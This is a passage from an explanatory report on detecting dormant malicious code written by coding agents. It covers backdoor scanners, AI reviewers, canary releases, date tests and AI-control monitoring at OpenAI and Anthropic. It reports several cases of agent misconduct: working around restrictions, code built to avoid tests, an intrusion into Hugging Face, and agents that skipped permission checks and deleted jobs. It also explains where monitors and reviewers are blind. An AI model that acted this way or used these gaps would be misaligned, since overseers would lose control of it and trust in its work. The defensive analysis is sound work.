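On a harder benchmark, based on a water-treatment plant, the tool found 149 of 150 malicious programs without a false alarm, but only by approximating code it could not translate exactly. The strict version, whose proofs are sound, found only 75 of them. On a later edition of the benchmark, even the approximating version found only 73 of 150, because the calculations took too long.

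The method also finds only endless loops and violations of written rules. Controllers are small, and engineers already know much of what a controller must never do. Engineers at an online shop can easily write a rule that no price may be negative, but they would find it much harder to write one that separates every proper use of customers' records from every improper one.

### Searching for the condition: *Not In My Git Yard*

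*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, a tool that looks for backdoors by both reading code and running it. Lily is used when a programmer commits a change to shared code and when a distributor such as Debian considers a new release of someone else's program.

Lily builds on fuzzing, a form of testing that runs a program on many automatically generated inputs. The fuzzer keeps any input that reaches code that earlier inputs didn't reach, then tries variations of it. This makes it an active search for unusual cases, which a canary release encounters only if customers happen to trigger them. For each input it keeps, Lily records which kinds of request the program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. It raises an alarm only if that combination is unusual for the new version and the old version behaves differently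 on the same input. It then identifies the changed lines involved and shows them to a reviewer.

The researchers tested Lily on 13 open-source programs, using three backdoors from real attacks and ten realistic synthetic ones. They checked every change 20 times because fuzzing involves chance.

| Stage | Test cases | Runs that detected the backdoor | Runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | 432 harmless, 13 backdoored | 90% | 0.2% |
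| Release | 50 harmless, 50 backdoored | 83% | 4.3% |

Lily caught every backdoor in at least one of its 20 runs. Running it for an hour instead of ten minutes improved detection only slightly. The low false-alarm rates depend on flagging only what is both new and unusual. Lily raised false alarms in 58% of the runs on harmless releases when the researchers had it flag everything new, and in 20% when they had it flag everything unusual. The false-alarm rate averaged 4.3% but varied widely between programs. Two releases of one sound library, which Lily flagged every time, accounted for 40 of the 43 false alarms on releases.

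Lily's reports are short enough to read. Successive releases of the web language PHP differed by an average of 2.1 million lines. Lily narrowed these down to about 11, which revealed the backdoor.

Each check took ten minutes on four processor cores. Checking 10,000 changes a week would take about 6,700 core-hours, or 40 cores running continuously, which a large firm could easily afford.

Each of the 13 backdoors responds to a particular input, which a fuzzer might generate. None is triggered by a date, so the results do not show how well Lily would find date-triggered code like that in the NuGet packages. Lily also examines only new changes. For code already in a program, Kokkonis and colleagues recommend a separate audit with one of their earlier tools. Such an audit often takes several hours and usually raises several false alarms.

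### AI reviewers

Deciding whether a condition has an innocent purpose requires some understanding of what the program is for. Language models can read every change, and they are better suited to this task than conventional scanners, which mainly look for known bad patterns.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, checked whether AI reviewers that block a bad change do so for the right reason. They gave CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, 31 pull requests that each introduced a security vulnerability or left one only partly fixed. CodeRabbit blocked 24 of them but identified the real vulnerability in only 16 of those. In the other eight, a programmer could have fixed everything CodeRabbit reported and still left the program open to attack.

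The researchers' own tool, PRGuard, proposes a specific vulnerability and then checks it against the rest of the code in a separate step. It blocked 22 of the 31 cases and identified the vulnerability in 22. The comparison may favour PRGuard slightly, because it had discovered 12 of the vulnerabilities earlier while running on a different model. CodeQL, a conventional scanner, identified none of the vulnerabilities in the 21 cases that its standard rules covered.

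The study did not test code that its author had set to activate later.

AI reviewers also tend to be lenient. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on patches that looked plausible but were wrong. At every setting, the models wrongly accepted far more patches than they wrongly rejected. The errors in those patches were unintentional, and an author who deliberately disguised bad code could presumably get it accepted at least as often.

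Developers sometimes make automated code reviewers lenient on purpose. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained the reviewer in its Codex coding agent to raise fewer false alarms, accepting that it would miss some problems, because programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. This makes sense for ordinary bugs, many of which a canary would catch later. But a canary may never catch dormant code, so a clean review from such a reviewer is weaker evidence that none is present.

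### Two harmful changes in 10,000

Suppose 2 of a firm's next 10,000 changes contain dormant malicious code, and a reviewer catches 90% of harmful changes and wrongly flags 1% of the others. On average, the reviewer would catch 1.8 harmful changes (2 × 0.9) and raise about 100 false alarms (9,998 × 0.01). A flagged change would then have about a 1 in 57 chance of being harmful (1.8/101.8).

Catching every harmful change would barely alter that figure, since there would still be 100 false alarms for two real ones. Reducing false alarms helps much more, as Datadog, which sells monitoring software, found with an AI reviewer for malicious changes. Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues report in *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs* that the company handles nearly 10,000 pull requests a week. An early version of the reviewer wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless changes, which would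 be about 1,000 a week. Six months of work on its instructions and test data brought the rate below 0.03%, or about three a week.

Lamb and colleagues also report a balanced accuracy above 93.5%, which is the average of the share of malicious changes caught and the share of harmless ones passed. Because nearly all harmless changes pass, the reviewer must have caught at least about 87% of the malicious ones in the test set. The false-alarm rate probably comes from live use, because a test set of a few hundred changes is too small to measure a rate of three in 10,000. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, and the number of malicious changes the reviewer missed cannot be determined from live use.

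The table applies the published rates to the same 10,000 changes.

| Reviewer | Harmful changes caught, out of 2 | False alarms | Chance that a flagged change is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 1.8 | 100 | 1.8% |
| PRGuard with the DeepSeek model | 1.6 | 800 | 0.2% |
| Lily, on commits | 1.8 | 20 | 8% |
| Datadog's reviewer | 1.7 | 3 | 37% |

The tools can't be ranked from these rows, because each faced a different test. For example, PRGuard's false alarms came from 50 harmless changes to security-sensitive code, which is harder to judge than most code. The rate of two harmful changes in 10,000 is also invented, and nobody knows the true rate. If only two changes in a million were harmful, even Datadog's reviewer would raise about 300 false alarms for every 1.7 harmful changes it caught.

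Checking a hundred false alarms may still be worthwhile. If each alarm takes half an hour to check, the example firm spends 51 hours and finds 1.8 harmful changes, or about 28 hours for each. That much labor costs far less than Lu's sabotage cost his employer. The greater difficulty, as with canaries, is keeping people attentive through so many false alarms.

Passing the example reviewer's check also lowers the estimated chance that a change is harmful, from one in 5,000 to about one in 50,000. A clean canary release might not lower it at all.

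### Is an AI reviewer independent of an AI author?

A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers tend to miss the same harmful changes. Suppose each misses 100 of every 1,000 harmful changes. If their misses are independent, 10 get past both. If the second reviewer misses half of what the first missed, 50 get through. If they always miss the same ones, 100 get through, as many as with one reviewer.

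*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewing model is not an independent check on code written by a model from the same family, because the two share their design and training and so are "two samples from the same prior". Without a separate statement of what the code should do, the reviewing model can only compare the code with itself.

A reviewing model from another company is better but not fully independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one collection of tests and 60% on another, at least about double the baseline rates. Models agreed more often when they came from the same company, shared an architecture or were more accurate. Shared blind spots may therefore become more common as models improve.

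A model can still find unintentional errors in its own work. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) found that self-review helped Codex GPT-5.5 but added little for Claude Opus 4.7, probably because Claude had already checked its work more thoroughly while writing.

At OpenAI, the same underlying model wrote and reviewed code in Codex. Trębacz and colleagues report that programmers changed the code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on Codex-written pull requests, compared with 53% for human-written ones, and conclude that the reviewer was similarly effective on both. But these percentages measure how useful its comments were and are weak evidence of what it missed. In a separate test on problems that people had already found, the reviewer caught a larger share in human-written code than in Codex-written code. Trębacz and colleagues also watch for signs that the model is learning to avoid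 its own checks, though they cannot measure this directly.

When an agent writes harmful code deliberately, a reviewer from the same model family is most useful if the cause is prompt injection and least useful if it is a fault in the model itself. If hostile instructions in a file misled an otherwise sound agent, a second copy that hasn't read the file may judge the code fairly. But if an attacker has backdoored the model, a reviewer running on the same model has the same backdoor. If the model is misaligned, the reviewer might share the agent's aims.

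Firms may not know which model an AI product uses. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found tens of thousands of cases in which one company's AI product reviewed another's work. Public records rarely show the underlying model, so two products with different names could run on the same one. The study does not show whether a mix of reviewers reduces shared blind spots.

### How much can people review?

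Human reviewers were struggling to keep up even before coding agents became common. At Cloudflare, the median wait for a first review was often several hours, according to the company's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026). Programmers and agents have since more than doubled their monthly commits on GitHub, from 1.4 billion in April 2026 to 2.9 billion in August, according to GitHub figures cited by Chen and colleagues.

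Reviewing 10,000 pull requests a week at 15 minutes each would take 2,500 hours, or the full working time of about 62 people. Fifteen minutes is also a short time to find deliberately hidden code. Even the student who recognised the malicious pull request in July 2026 had to run the code to be sure.

A firm could let AI read every change and have people read only the ones it flags. In the example, that leaves people with about 100 changes a week, which a small team could study properly. But nobody would read the harmful changes that the AI missed. At 10,000 changes a week, one harmful change would get through about every five weeks. If people also read a random 2% of the unflagged changes, roughly 200 more a week, they would have only a 2% chance of seeing each one the AI missed. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk because teams may start to treat a clean AI review as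 a guarantee.

At its highest level, SLSA's *Source*, an industry standard for controlling changes to a project's code, requires two "trusted persons" to agree to every change. It defines a trusted person as a human, so an AI reviewer doesn't count. A programmer's change needs approval from one colleague, but on a strict reading, an agent's change needs approval from two people if the agent counts as the submitter. A firm could avoid the extra review by naming the developer who started the agent as the submitter, although that developer may never have read the code.

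The standard lets an organisation exempt a "trusted robot", such as a program that routinely copies code. The robot must act only in explicitly defined situations, and no one person acting alone can have the ability to influence its identity or code. A coding agent that takes on open-ended tasks hardly fits that description.

### Does the released program match the reviewed code?

People review source code, but computers usually run a program built from it. The SolarWinds intruders added their backdoor during the build, so reviewing the company's source code alone would not have revealed it. Reproducible builds and provenance records address this problem.

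A build is reproducible if anyone who independently builds the same source gets a bit-for-bit identical program. A second organisation can build the program on its own machines and compare the results. If the results differ, something other than the source has affected one of them. In May 2026, Debian began blocking packages from its next release if they are new and fail this test, or if they used to pass it and no longer do, according to Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026).

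A provenance record lets an operator check a program's source and build without rebuilding it. SLSA defines such records in increasingly strict levels, but notes that they do not show whether programmers followed secure practices and do not address organisations that deliberately produce malicious software.

A malicious program can even have a valid record. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious packages under the name of TanStack, a software project. SLSA (2026) explains that the packages had valid records naming the right source and build process because the attackers had run their own code inside that process. A build system that met SLSA's stricter requirements for keeping builds separate would have stopped the attack. An independent rebuild would have exposed it, since a clean machine would have produced a different program. A simple alarm would also have exposed it, because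 the system had logged as failures both builds that published the packages.

Independent rebuilds and provenance records don't help if the harmful code is in the source that reviewers approved. Every rebuild would include the same dormant code, and every record would correctly trace it to an approved change. This is the most likely situation with a coding agent, which normally submits source code.

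The records are still useful to investigators if they are detailed enough. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* recommends recording which AI products and model versions wrote and reviewed each change, and what part people played. If a firm later learned that one version of a model had a backdoor, it could list every change that version wrote or approved and review those first.

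## What would a release system have to add for strategic authors?

Some harmful changes will get past any review, so the release system needs its own protections. Published reliability and security practices could correct the assumptions behind an ordinary canary release, but engineers developed most of those practices to catch mistakes. Only two appear to have been tested against deliberately harmful designs in published work.

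| Addition to the release system | Assumption it repairs | Tested against deliberate authors? |
|---|---|---|
| Record of which new code ran, with the rest switched off | All the new code ran during the canary | Yes, but on computer chips |
| Tests under other dates and settings | Later conditions will resemble those of the canary | Partly, on six computer worms |
| Staged rollout of settings and data | Only a new program can introduce a fault | No |
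| Lasting control group | Faults appear within the observation window | No |
| Rollout controls that the author cannot change | The author does not influence the test | No |
| Approval of the release by a second party | The author wants the release to be safe | No |

### Recording which code ran

The faulty code behind the Google Cloud outage of June 2025 never ran during its rollout, and nothing in the release process flagged this. Programmers normally use code coverage, a record of which parts of a program ran, to find gaps in their tests. An operator could collect the same record from a canary and hold the release until someone has dealt with the new code that did not run.

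Suppose a coding agent changes the online shop's price lookup. The change adds 20 decisions with two outcomes each, which makes 40 branches. The canary handles 30,000 requests without a failure, and its record shows that 37 of the branches ran at least once. The release system holds the change and sends the three branches that did not run to an engineer who did not write the change.

The first branch handles a currency that no customer used during the canary. The engineer requests a price in that currency from a test copy of the shop and gets the correct amount. The second handles the loss of the price database, so the engineer disconnects the database from the test copy and checks that the shop shows the last known price. The third depends on the date. The agent wrote in its notes that this branch starts a winter sale, and when the engineer sets the test copy's clock to that day, the discounts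 appear. If the branch had done something else, or if nobody could explain its purpose, the engineer would have rejected the change.

The firm could also release the 37 branches at once and put the other three behind a feature flag that is initially off. A request that reached one of the three would then get the old behaviour and alert an engineer. The flags that Google promised after its outage will also be off initially. Congdon says a flag can be hard to add if a change takes effect only when the program restarts, or if it belongs to a large reorganisation of the code with no separate piece to switch off. The operator also has to make a new record when the flag is turned on.

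The record has to cover branches as well as blocks of code. The documentation for LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building programs, explains the difference. Suppose the shop applies a discount if the customer has a coupon, and then shows the price. If every customer in the canary has a coupon, every block runs, but the program never skips the discount. A record of branches would show this gap, which a record of blocks would miss.

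The closest published test of this idea involved hardware. *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base* (Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues, 2010) considers a rogue engineer who hides a harmful circuit in a processor's design. Its system, BlueChip, treats any circuit that never affects a result during design tests as suspect and removes it, then adds a check that raises an alert whenever the missing circuit would have made a difference. After an alert, software computes the result the processor's specification requires, so removing a harmless circuit by mistake slows the processor down but should not break it.

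The researchers planted three harmful circuits in a real processor design, and BlueChip stopped all three. The processor could keep working after two of the attacks, but the third left it repeating the same alert. This supports the principle, although three attacks are a small sample and the researchers wrote them themselves. Software is a harder case in one respect, because a new feature in a shop may have no earlier behaviour to return to, whereas a processor has an exact specification to fall back on.

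Hicks and colleagues considered using code coverage, as in the 40-branch example, and rejected it as too weak. Every line of a design can run during testing without the harmful part ever affecting a result, so BlueChip checks for effects on results instead. Coverage has the same limitation for code written in good faith. A line that divides the cost of an order by the number of items can work 30,000 times and then fail on the first empty order. A branch that ran once has not been tested on every input, so the 37 branches in the example still depend on review and further testing.

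Recording also slows programs down. *SlipCover* (2023) presents a tool that records which lines and branches of a Python program run, with a median slowdown of 5%. It suggests running the tool in live services to find code that no customer uses, so that programmers can remove it. The unused code found this way would include dormant code. In a canary, the control group would need the same recording, because otherwise the recording alone would make the new version look slower.

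*Assessing the Feasibility of Selective Instrumentation for Runtime Code Coverage* (2026) records coverage only for functions that programmers have recently added or changed, because recording everything is too slow in large video games. A release system needs coverage of the same functions, and limiting the record to them links each entry to a particular change. The study found that recording could make automated tests fail, for example by making them time out or by disturbing physics simulations.

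The larger burden is the engineers' time. If each unexecuted branch takes ten minutes to examine, the three in the example take half an hour. A team that releases 20 such changes a day would spend ten hours on them, so it would need automated tests to run most of the rare branches first. *Productive Coverage* (2024) notes that a bare list of unexecuted code is of little use, because developers still have to judge which parts matter. It instead highlights code that resembles code already tested or often run in production. That is a sensible way to find valuable missing tests, but a search for dormant code needs to start with code that has no clear reason to exist.

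Comparing two records of which code ran can produce a shorter list. A patent, *Analysis of code coverage differences across environments*, describes software that compares records from live machines with records from another environment. A firm could use this to list code that ran in the canary but not in the automated tests. The agent in AISI's exercise included a check meant to keep its code from running in such tests. A difference of that kind would give engineers a reason to look, though many such differences would be innocent.

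### Testing under other dates and settings

A canary runs code only on the current date, but testers can set a test computer's clock to any date. Programmers set clocks forward in the late 1990s to find out before 1 January 2000 which programs would fail. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year and so could not tell 2000 from 1900.

*Validating Year 2000 Compliance* (van Deursen, Klint and Sellink, 1997) describes how to check a repaired program by "time travelling", or running it with the clock set to a future date. It lists the dates most likely to cause trouble, including the night of 31 December 1999 and 29 February 2000, and adds daily, weekly and monthly tasks. At a minimum, the tests must run every statement that the repair changed or that uses a date, and every request to the operating system for the date. Testers also run the old and new programs on the same data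 and compare the results, which should differ only in the treatment of dates.

The same method would have exposed some of the faults described earlier. Microsoft's cloud would have failed a test with the clock set to 29 February 2012. After their trigger dates, the NuGet packages crash a program on one query in five on average, so a test that made 20 queries with the clock set to 2029 would have had a 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%, chance of crashing.

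Testers have to decide how far ahead to test. Van Deursen and colleagues used a horizon of 50 years and noted that mortgage programs handle dates 30 years away. If the shop's tests take ten minutes, running them once for each of the 1,826 days in five years would take about 304 hours on one machine, or less than eight hours on 40.

Settings are harder to cover because each added on/off flag doubles the number of combinations. Ten flags have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, and testing all of them on every day for five years would take one machine more than 35 years. A smaller plan could test every date with the usual settings and every combination with today's date. This would take 2,850 runs, or about 20 days on one machine, but would miss any effect that needs both an unusual date and an unusual setting. The tests can also include only conditions that somebody thinks of. To reveal Lu's kill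 switch, they would have had to disable his account.

In its 1997 guide *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, GAO, the US government's audit office, expected agencies to need more than a year to test their most important systems, and thought testing might use over half of their year-2000 budgets. Agencies would probably need a separate test facility, because moving the clock on a live system could damage its data. Testers of modern services also need an isolated copy, with its own security certificates, because moving a clock forward by a year can make certificates expire.

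Ordinary tests are a poor way to find code that activates later. Route Fifty's *Beat the Clock* (1998) quotes a practitioner, Carrai, who estimated that the standard tests programmers rerun after each change covered less than 20% of a program's date logic. Carrai recommended using code coverage to check the rest, with the clock advanced in some tests and not in others. Coverage complements date tests by showing which date-dependent branches they have not reached. Even so, GAO estimated that formal testing finds only 80–90% of software errors, even when nobody is trying to hide them.

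*Temporal Search* (Crandall, Wassermann and colleagues, 2006) provides some evidence from code written to do harm. The researchers studied six real worms, which are malicious programs that spread between computers. They ran an infected system in a simulated computer, changed the speed of its clock slightly, and looked for stored numbers whose rate of change shifted with it. By tracing how the worms used those numbers, they found conditions based on the day of the month in four of the six. Manual analysis suggested that a better version of the tool would find all the worms' time conditions. However, the researchers already knew the programs were malicious, and they concluded that an attacker who knew the technique could evade it.

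### Staging settings and data

Changing the clock on a test machine is necessary because a date reaches the whole live service at once. Settings and data can be released gradually. If a new setting goes to 1% of the machines first, dormant code that depends on it activates only there, and the operator can compare those machines with a healthy control group. This works even if the operator doesn't know that the dormant code exists.

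Google defines a canary as a test of any change to a service, including its settings and data, and says that new programs or settings trigger most of its incidents. But firms have often sent new settings everywhere at once, as Cloudflare did before its December 2025 outage. Another Cloudflare outage the month before began with an automatic update to its bot-detection system, according to Plushcap's summary of the company's recovery plan.

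After the December outage, Cloudflare wrote that near-instant changes are often useful but rarely necessary, and began work on releasing settings the way it releases programs. In *Code Orange* (2026), published on 1 May, Cloudflare announced that it had finished this work and named a new tool, Snapstone, for safer changes to settings. Cloudflare says the work would have prevented both outages. That is plausible, since in each case a single change reached every server before anyone could see its effect, but it is the company's own judgement, and both outages were accidents.

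Releasing data in stages leaves different parts of a service with different data for a while. A customer of Google's cloud might have a new quota in one region and the old quota in another. Hochstein asks what new problems this could cause, and wonders whether Google will one day report an outage caused by such a mismatch. Some changes, such as a rule that blocks an attack already in progress, also lose their value if they arrive slowly.

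A staged settings change can also lead engineers to blame the setting rather than the dormant code it activated. If the first 1% of machines fail, engineers are likely to restore the old setting, and the failures then stop. But the dormant code is still installed on every machine. Before closing the incident, the team has to ask why the setting caused harm. An execution record helps by showing which code ran for the first time when the setting changed.

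### Keeping a control group after full release

The control group normally disappears when a release is complete, because every machine then runs the new version. An operator could instead leave 1% of the service on the old version for 90 days, which would extend the comparison without delaying the release for the other 99%. If the new version starts failing in the second month and the old one doesn't, engineers know at once that the fault arrived with a recent release.

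Published precedents are shorter. GAO suggested running old and converted systems side by side during the year 2000 changeover. At CloudKitchens, the original canary system added two machines to a service of 18, one as a baseline and one with the new version, so the canary received 5% of the traffic. Dauginis and Chen report that after several months of improvements, the system caught 82% more bad releases than in the previous quarter, with only 28% more canary releases. That is about 42% more per canary release. The gain shows that better comparisons catch more mistakes, but it doesn't measure harm that starts months later.

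The control group also has to be large enough to reveal a fault. In a service with 10,000 requests a minute, a 1% control group handles 144,000 requests a day. If 0.1% of requests normally fail, the group has about 144 failures a day, and chance can move that figure by about 24 in either direction. A fault in the new version would have to cause roughly 2,400 extra failures a day across the rest of the service to show up clearly in the comparison. A crash or a lockout would easily cause more than that, but a leak of customers' records might not cause any failed requests.

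Running old software for 90 days leaves its users without new features and, more seriously, without security fixes. The operator would have to add urgent fixes to the old version, and each fix would make it less useful as a comparison. The old version must also be able to read data that the new one writes, which was a problem at CloudKitchens even during short canaries.

Frequent releases make it harder to keep control groups. A team that releases 20 changes a day makes 1,800 releases in 90 days and can't keep a control group for each. It could start one group a month and keep three at a time. A difference between two consecutive groups could then come from any of about 600 changes. If engineers can reproduce the fault, they can test the version from the middle of the month, rule out half of the changes, and repeat with the rest. Ten such tests are enough to find one change among 600, because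 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

If the old version contains the same harmful code, both groups fail together, as they did on Microsoft's cloud in 2012.

### Separating the author from the rollout

None of these measures helps much if the author of a change can turn on its flag, choose its metrics or overrule a failed test. Google's canary system separates some of these powers. One tool releases the change and sets up the canary, while the Canary Analysis Service compares the two groups but cannot alter the live service. Davidovič and Beyer explain that the service returns a pass or fail and deliberately gives no confidence score, because the release tool would then need its own rules for acting on the score. The service can also report that it could not reach a verdict, and a release system designed for strategic authors should then hold the change.

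However, separating the programs does not necessarily separate the people who control them. Teams at Google can configure the analysis themselves, including which metrics to compare and which statistical tests to use. The service also learns what is normal for each program. If a user keeps retrying a release that has a dangerous fault, the service eventually treats the fault as normal and stops flagging it. Davidovič and Beyer expect this risk to shrink as people come to trust the system and investigate its failures. A strategic author could still retry on purpose, so a second person should have to approve any retry after a failure.

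A stricter system would not let the author of a change alter that change's flags, metrics, alarm limits or share of traffic. This is technically possible, since Google's service already checks who is allowed to update a configuration before it stores the update. The firm would have to give a coding agent its own permissions, because an agent that works through a developer's account can do whatever the developer can. No published study appears to have tested flags locked in this way against a strategic author.

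Preventing authors from switching their own features on or off would slow repairs, because the person who wrote a feature often best understands how it is failing and may be the only one awake at night. A firm could let authors turn their own features off but not on, which would be safe for most features but not all. Turning off a security check can be as harmful as turning on a backdoor, and Cloudflare's December outage began when engineers turned something off.

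Firms that already require a second person to approve code could require another approval before anyone widens a release or turns on a flag. This later approver would have evidence that the code reviewer lacked. In the price-lookup example, the evidence is the list of three branches that did not run, the results of the date tests, and the comparison with the control group. It is more realistic to ask someone to read three branches closely than 40.

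BlueChip relies on a similar division of work. Hicks and colleagues assume that a rogue designer cannot compromise the final tests, because a separate group of engineers typically runs them. Many software teams write their own tests, so they would have to create this separation. Van Deursen and colleagues similarly recommended choosing test cases with a different analysis tool from the one that guided the repair. An approver that runs on the same AI model as the author would provide only weak separation, for the reasons that apply to AI reviewers. Even an independent approver can misunderstand a branch or approve it out of habit.

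### How long should operators watch?

Lengthening the observation window seems to be the simplest defence against delayed harm. The table shows what this would involve for a team that makes 20 changes a day and runs one canary at a time. The last column assumes that a security fix is ready just after another canary starts, so the fix must wait for that canary to finish and then complete its own. It excludes the staged rollout that follows.

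| Observation window | Changes in each release | Share of the year's dates covered | Longest wait for a security fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 minutes | 1 | 0.3% | 2.4 hours |
| 1 day | 20 | 0.3% | 2 days |
| 1 week | 140 | 1.9% | 2 weeks |
| 30 days | 600 | 8.2% | 60 days |
| 90 days | 1,800 | 25% | 180 days |

A 90-day window could leave a known flaw open for six months, and it would still miss three quarters of the dates in a year. It would also bundle 1,800 changes into one release. Google recommends small releases because they are easier to undo. If a team found a fault in a release this large, it would have to undo a lot of good work or take time to find the bad change. If coding agents doubled the team's output, every figure in the second column would double unless the team halved its windows.

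Long canary windows therefore seem a poor defence against dormant code. Tests with simulated dates can cover five years in a working day, and a long-term control group can extend the comparison for months without delaying the release. A window of a day or a week is still worthwhile for a critical service, because some accidental faults take that long to appear. AI output adds to the work of reviewing the execution record, because more changes leave more unexecuted branches. Agents can write tests for many of those branches, but a person independent of the author should examine any whose purpose is unclear.

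Urgent security fixes need a faster route, and Cloudflare revised its emergency procedures as part of its recovery plan. The waiting period is the easiest safeguard to shorten. A second approval and a short canary with an execution record take minutes or hours, so an emergency rarely justifies skipping them.

However, the rule about unexecuted branches has to change for these fixes. The branch that blocks an attack may well not have run, because nobody attacked the canary, and holding it behind a flag would leave the flaw open. Before the fix goes out, an engineer has to run that branch by sending a harmless imitation of the attack to a test copy.

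## What does watching the agent at work add?

A firm can use canary releases, execution records and date tests to examine the finished program. When a coding agent wrote the program, the firm can also examine how the agent worked, because the software that runs the agent can save every step. Davis Lu's employer had no such record of Lu writing his code.

Monitoring agents is part of an approach called AI control, in which the developer designs its oversight to prevent serious harm even if the model were working against the developer. The developer can also limit the model's access and require human approval for important steps. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists AI control among the company's safeguards.

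### What a session record contains

A session is one run of an agent on a task. A full record of it includes the instructions the agent received, the files and web pages it read, the commands it ran, the code it discarded, and the reasoning it wrote down. The pull request omits most of this.

An engineer could use the session record to check the agent's explanation that the date-dependent branch in the price lookup starts a winter sale. If a manager asked for a sale, the record contains the request. If the agent added the branch after reading instructions in a file that someone outside the firm wrote, the record contains that file. If the record contains neither, the engineer has good reason to reject the branch.

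The record can also show that an agent was thinking about how others would check its work. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 looked up when one of its targets was usually active, which nobody could have learned from the malicious code.

For dormant code, the main advantage of watching the agent at work is that evidence is available early. The activation condition may not be met for two years, but the agent's decision to include it is recorded the day it writes the code.

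How much a reviewer can learn from the record of an agent's work depends on why the agent wrote the code. The record includes any hostile instructions the agent received, and it shows a misaligned agent's actions and perhaps its plan. A backdoored model is harder to catch this way, because the cue that triggers the backdoor could be as ordinary as a year, and the model may write the flaw without reasoning about it.

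### OpenAI's tens of millions of sessions

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents that its staff use. After a session, another AI model reads everything the agent saw and did, including its reasoning, and sends the more serious cases to a person within 30 minutes. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of the company's most capable models. OpenAI said that the system covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and that the company was working to cover the rest, which came mainly from custom or local set-ups.

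The monitor read tens of millions of sessions over five months. It raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts and none at the highest level. OpenAI concluded that its agents could be too quick to work around restrictions in order to finish a task, but it found no sabotage or scheming.

A thousand alerts in five months is about 46 a week, few enough for people to investigate properly. The zero is harder to interpret because nobody knows how many serious cases there were to find. Suppose there were *N*, and the monitor had a probability *d* of catching each one, independently of the others. The chance that it missed them all is then

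(1 − *d*)ᴺ.

As with the rule of three, we can reject any *N* that would have given a zero less than 5% of the time. The table shows the largest *N* we can't reject.

| Chance of catching each serious case | Serious cases that could still have occurred |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |

The formula does not include the number of sessions. Reading tens of millions of sessions shows that serious cases were a small share of the total, unless the monitor missed nearly all of them, but one dormant change can be enough to bring down a service.

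The zero is therefore only as informative as the estimate of *d*. OpenAI said that its monitor had flagged everything employees had independently reported, as well as other behaviour they had missed. This is encouraging, but employees can only report what they notice, and dormant code shows few signs before it activates. A better test would have people write harmful sessions, including some that plant delayed code, and count how many the monitor catches.

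Another problem is that an OpenAI model monitoring other OpenAI models may share their blind spots, and a misaligned monitor might not report a misaligned agent. A researcher on the project has defended using one, saying that most of the misbehaviour they see comes from an obsession with completing the task, not from long-term aims. The team also runs other monitors, including older models, over each session. This protects reasonably well against a fault in one model, but less well against a fault that several generations share.

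Later in 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation rather than ordinary coding work. The March figures may have been accurate for the work they covered but a poor guide to what similar models would do elsewhere.

### Anthropic's samples

Anthropic reads some of its internal traffic in full and samples the rest. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's account of the company's report, describes two AI monitors that review activity afterward. One reads only the output of the agent's model, while the other also reads its input. The input matters in cases of prompt injection, because a monitor that reads only the output might see an agent install a package but not see the file containing the instruction to install it.

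Monitoring covers every response in one category of agent work, 25% of the coding agents' most consequential actions, and 0.2% or less of some other traffic. The monitor that covers both sides receives about half of the text from agent tools. Another automated stage removes false alarms, and researchers read the remaining sessions, about 50 a week.

Monitoring a small sample of sessions can reveal misbehavior that a model repeats often, but will usually miss a single act. A monitor that samples 0.2% of sessions has a one in 500 chance of reading any particular one. If a model misbehaved in 1,000 sessions, the monitor would have an 86% chance of reading at least one of them. According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in traffic that it sampled at 0.2%.

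Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring has weaknesses but gives the specifics only in an unredacted version of the report. It also had a METR employee spend three weeks in February and March 2026 trying to defeat the monitoring. The employee found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. This sort of test gives better evidence about *d* than a count of alerts from ordinary work.

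In one incident in the August report, an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, also unmonitored, that could act without the usual permission checks. One of them deleted a large number of computing jobs, and people found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this without a record. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, although its monitoring still does not cover all use of such machines. If the agent had added a few lines of dormant code instead, no jobs would have disappeared and probably nobody would have investigated.

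Anthropic also monitors pull requests. It named this as a separate safeguard in its pilot report (Anthropic, 2025) and again in its February 2026 *Risk Report*. A pull-request monitor can read changes from agents whose sessions nobody recorded, but like any other AI reviewer, it has only the finished change to judge.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour alignment review that Anthropic introduced before giving agents based on a new model wider internal use. According to Anthropic, the most concerning behaviour of Mythos Preview emerged only later, in monitored use, and long-running sessions were hard to test in 24 hours. The institute concludes that oversight should depend less on tests before deployment and more on staged deployment, live monitoring and incident handling. The evidence supports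 continued monitoring, but a model can behave well during a staged deployment and misbehave afterwards, just as its code can pass a canary release and activate later.

### When the reasoning leaves something out

Monitors depend heavily on what agents write in their reasoning, and training can make that reasoning less informative. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes Google's October 2026 safety report on a small training run that was not part of any production model. The run was meant to reward good solutions, but it accidentally also penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning.

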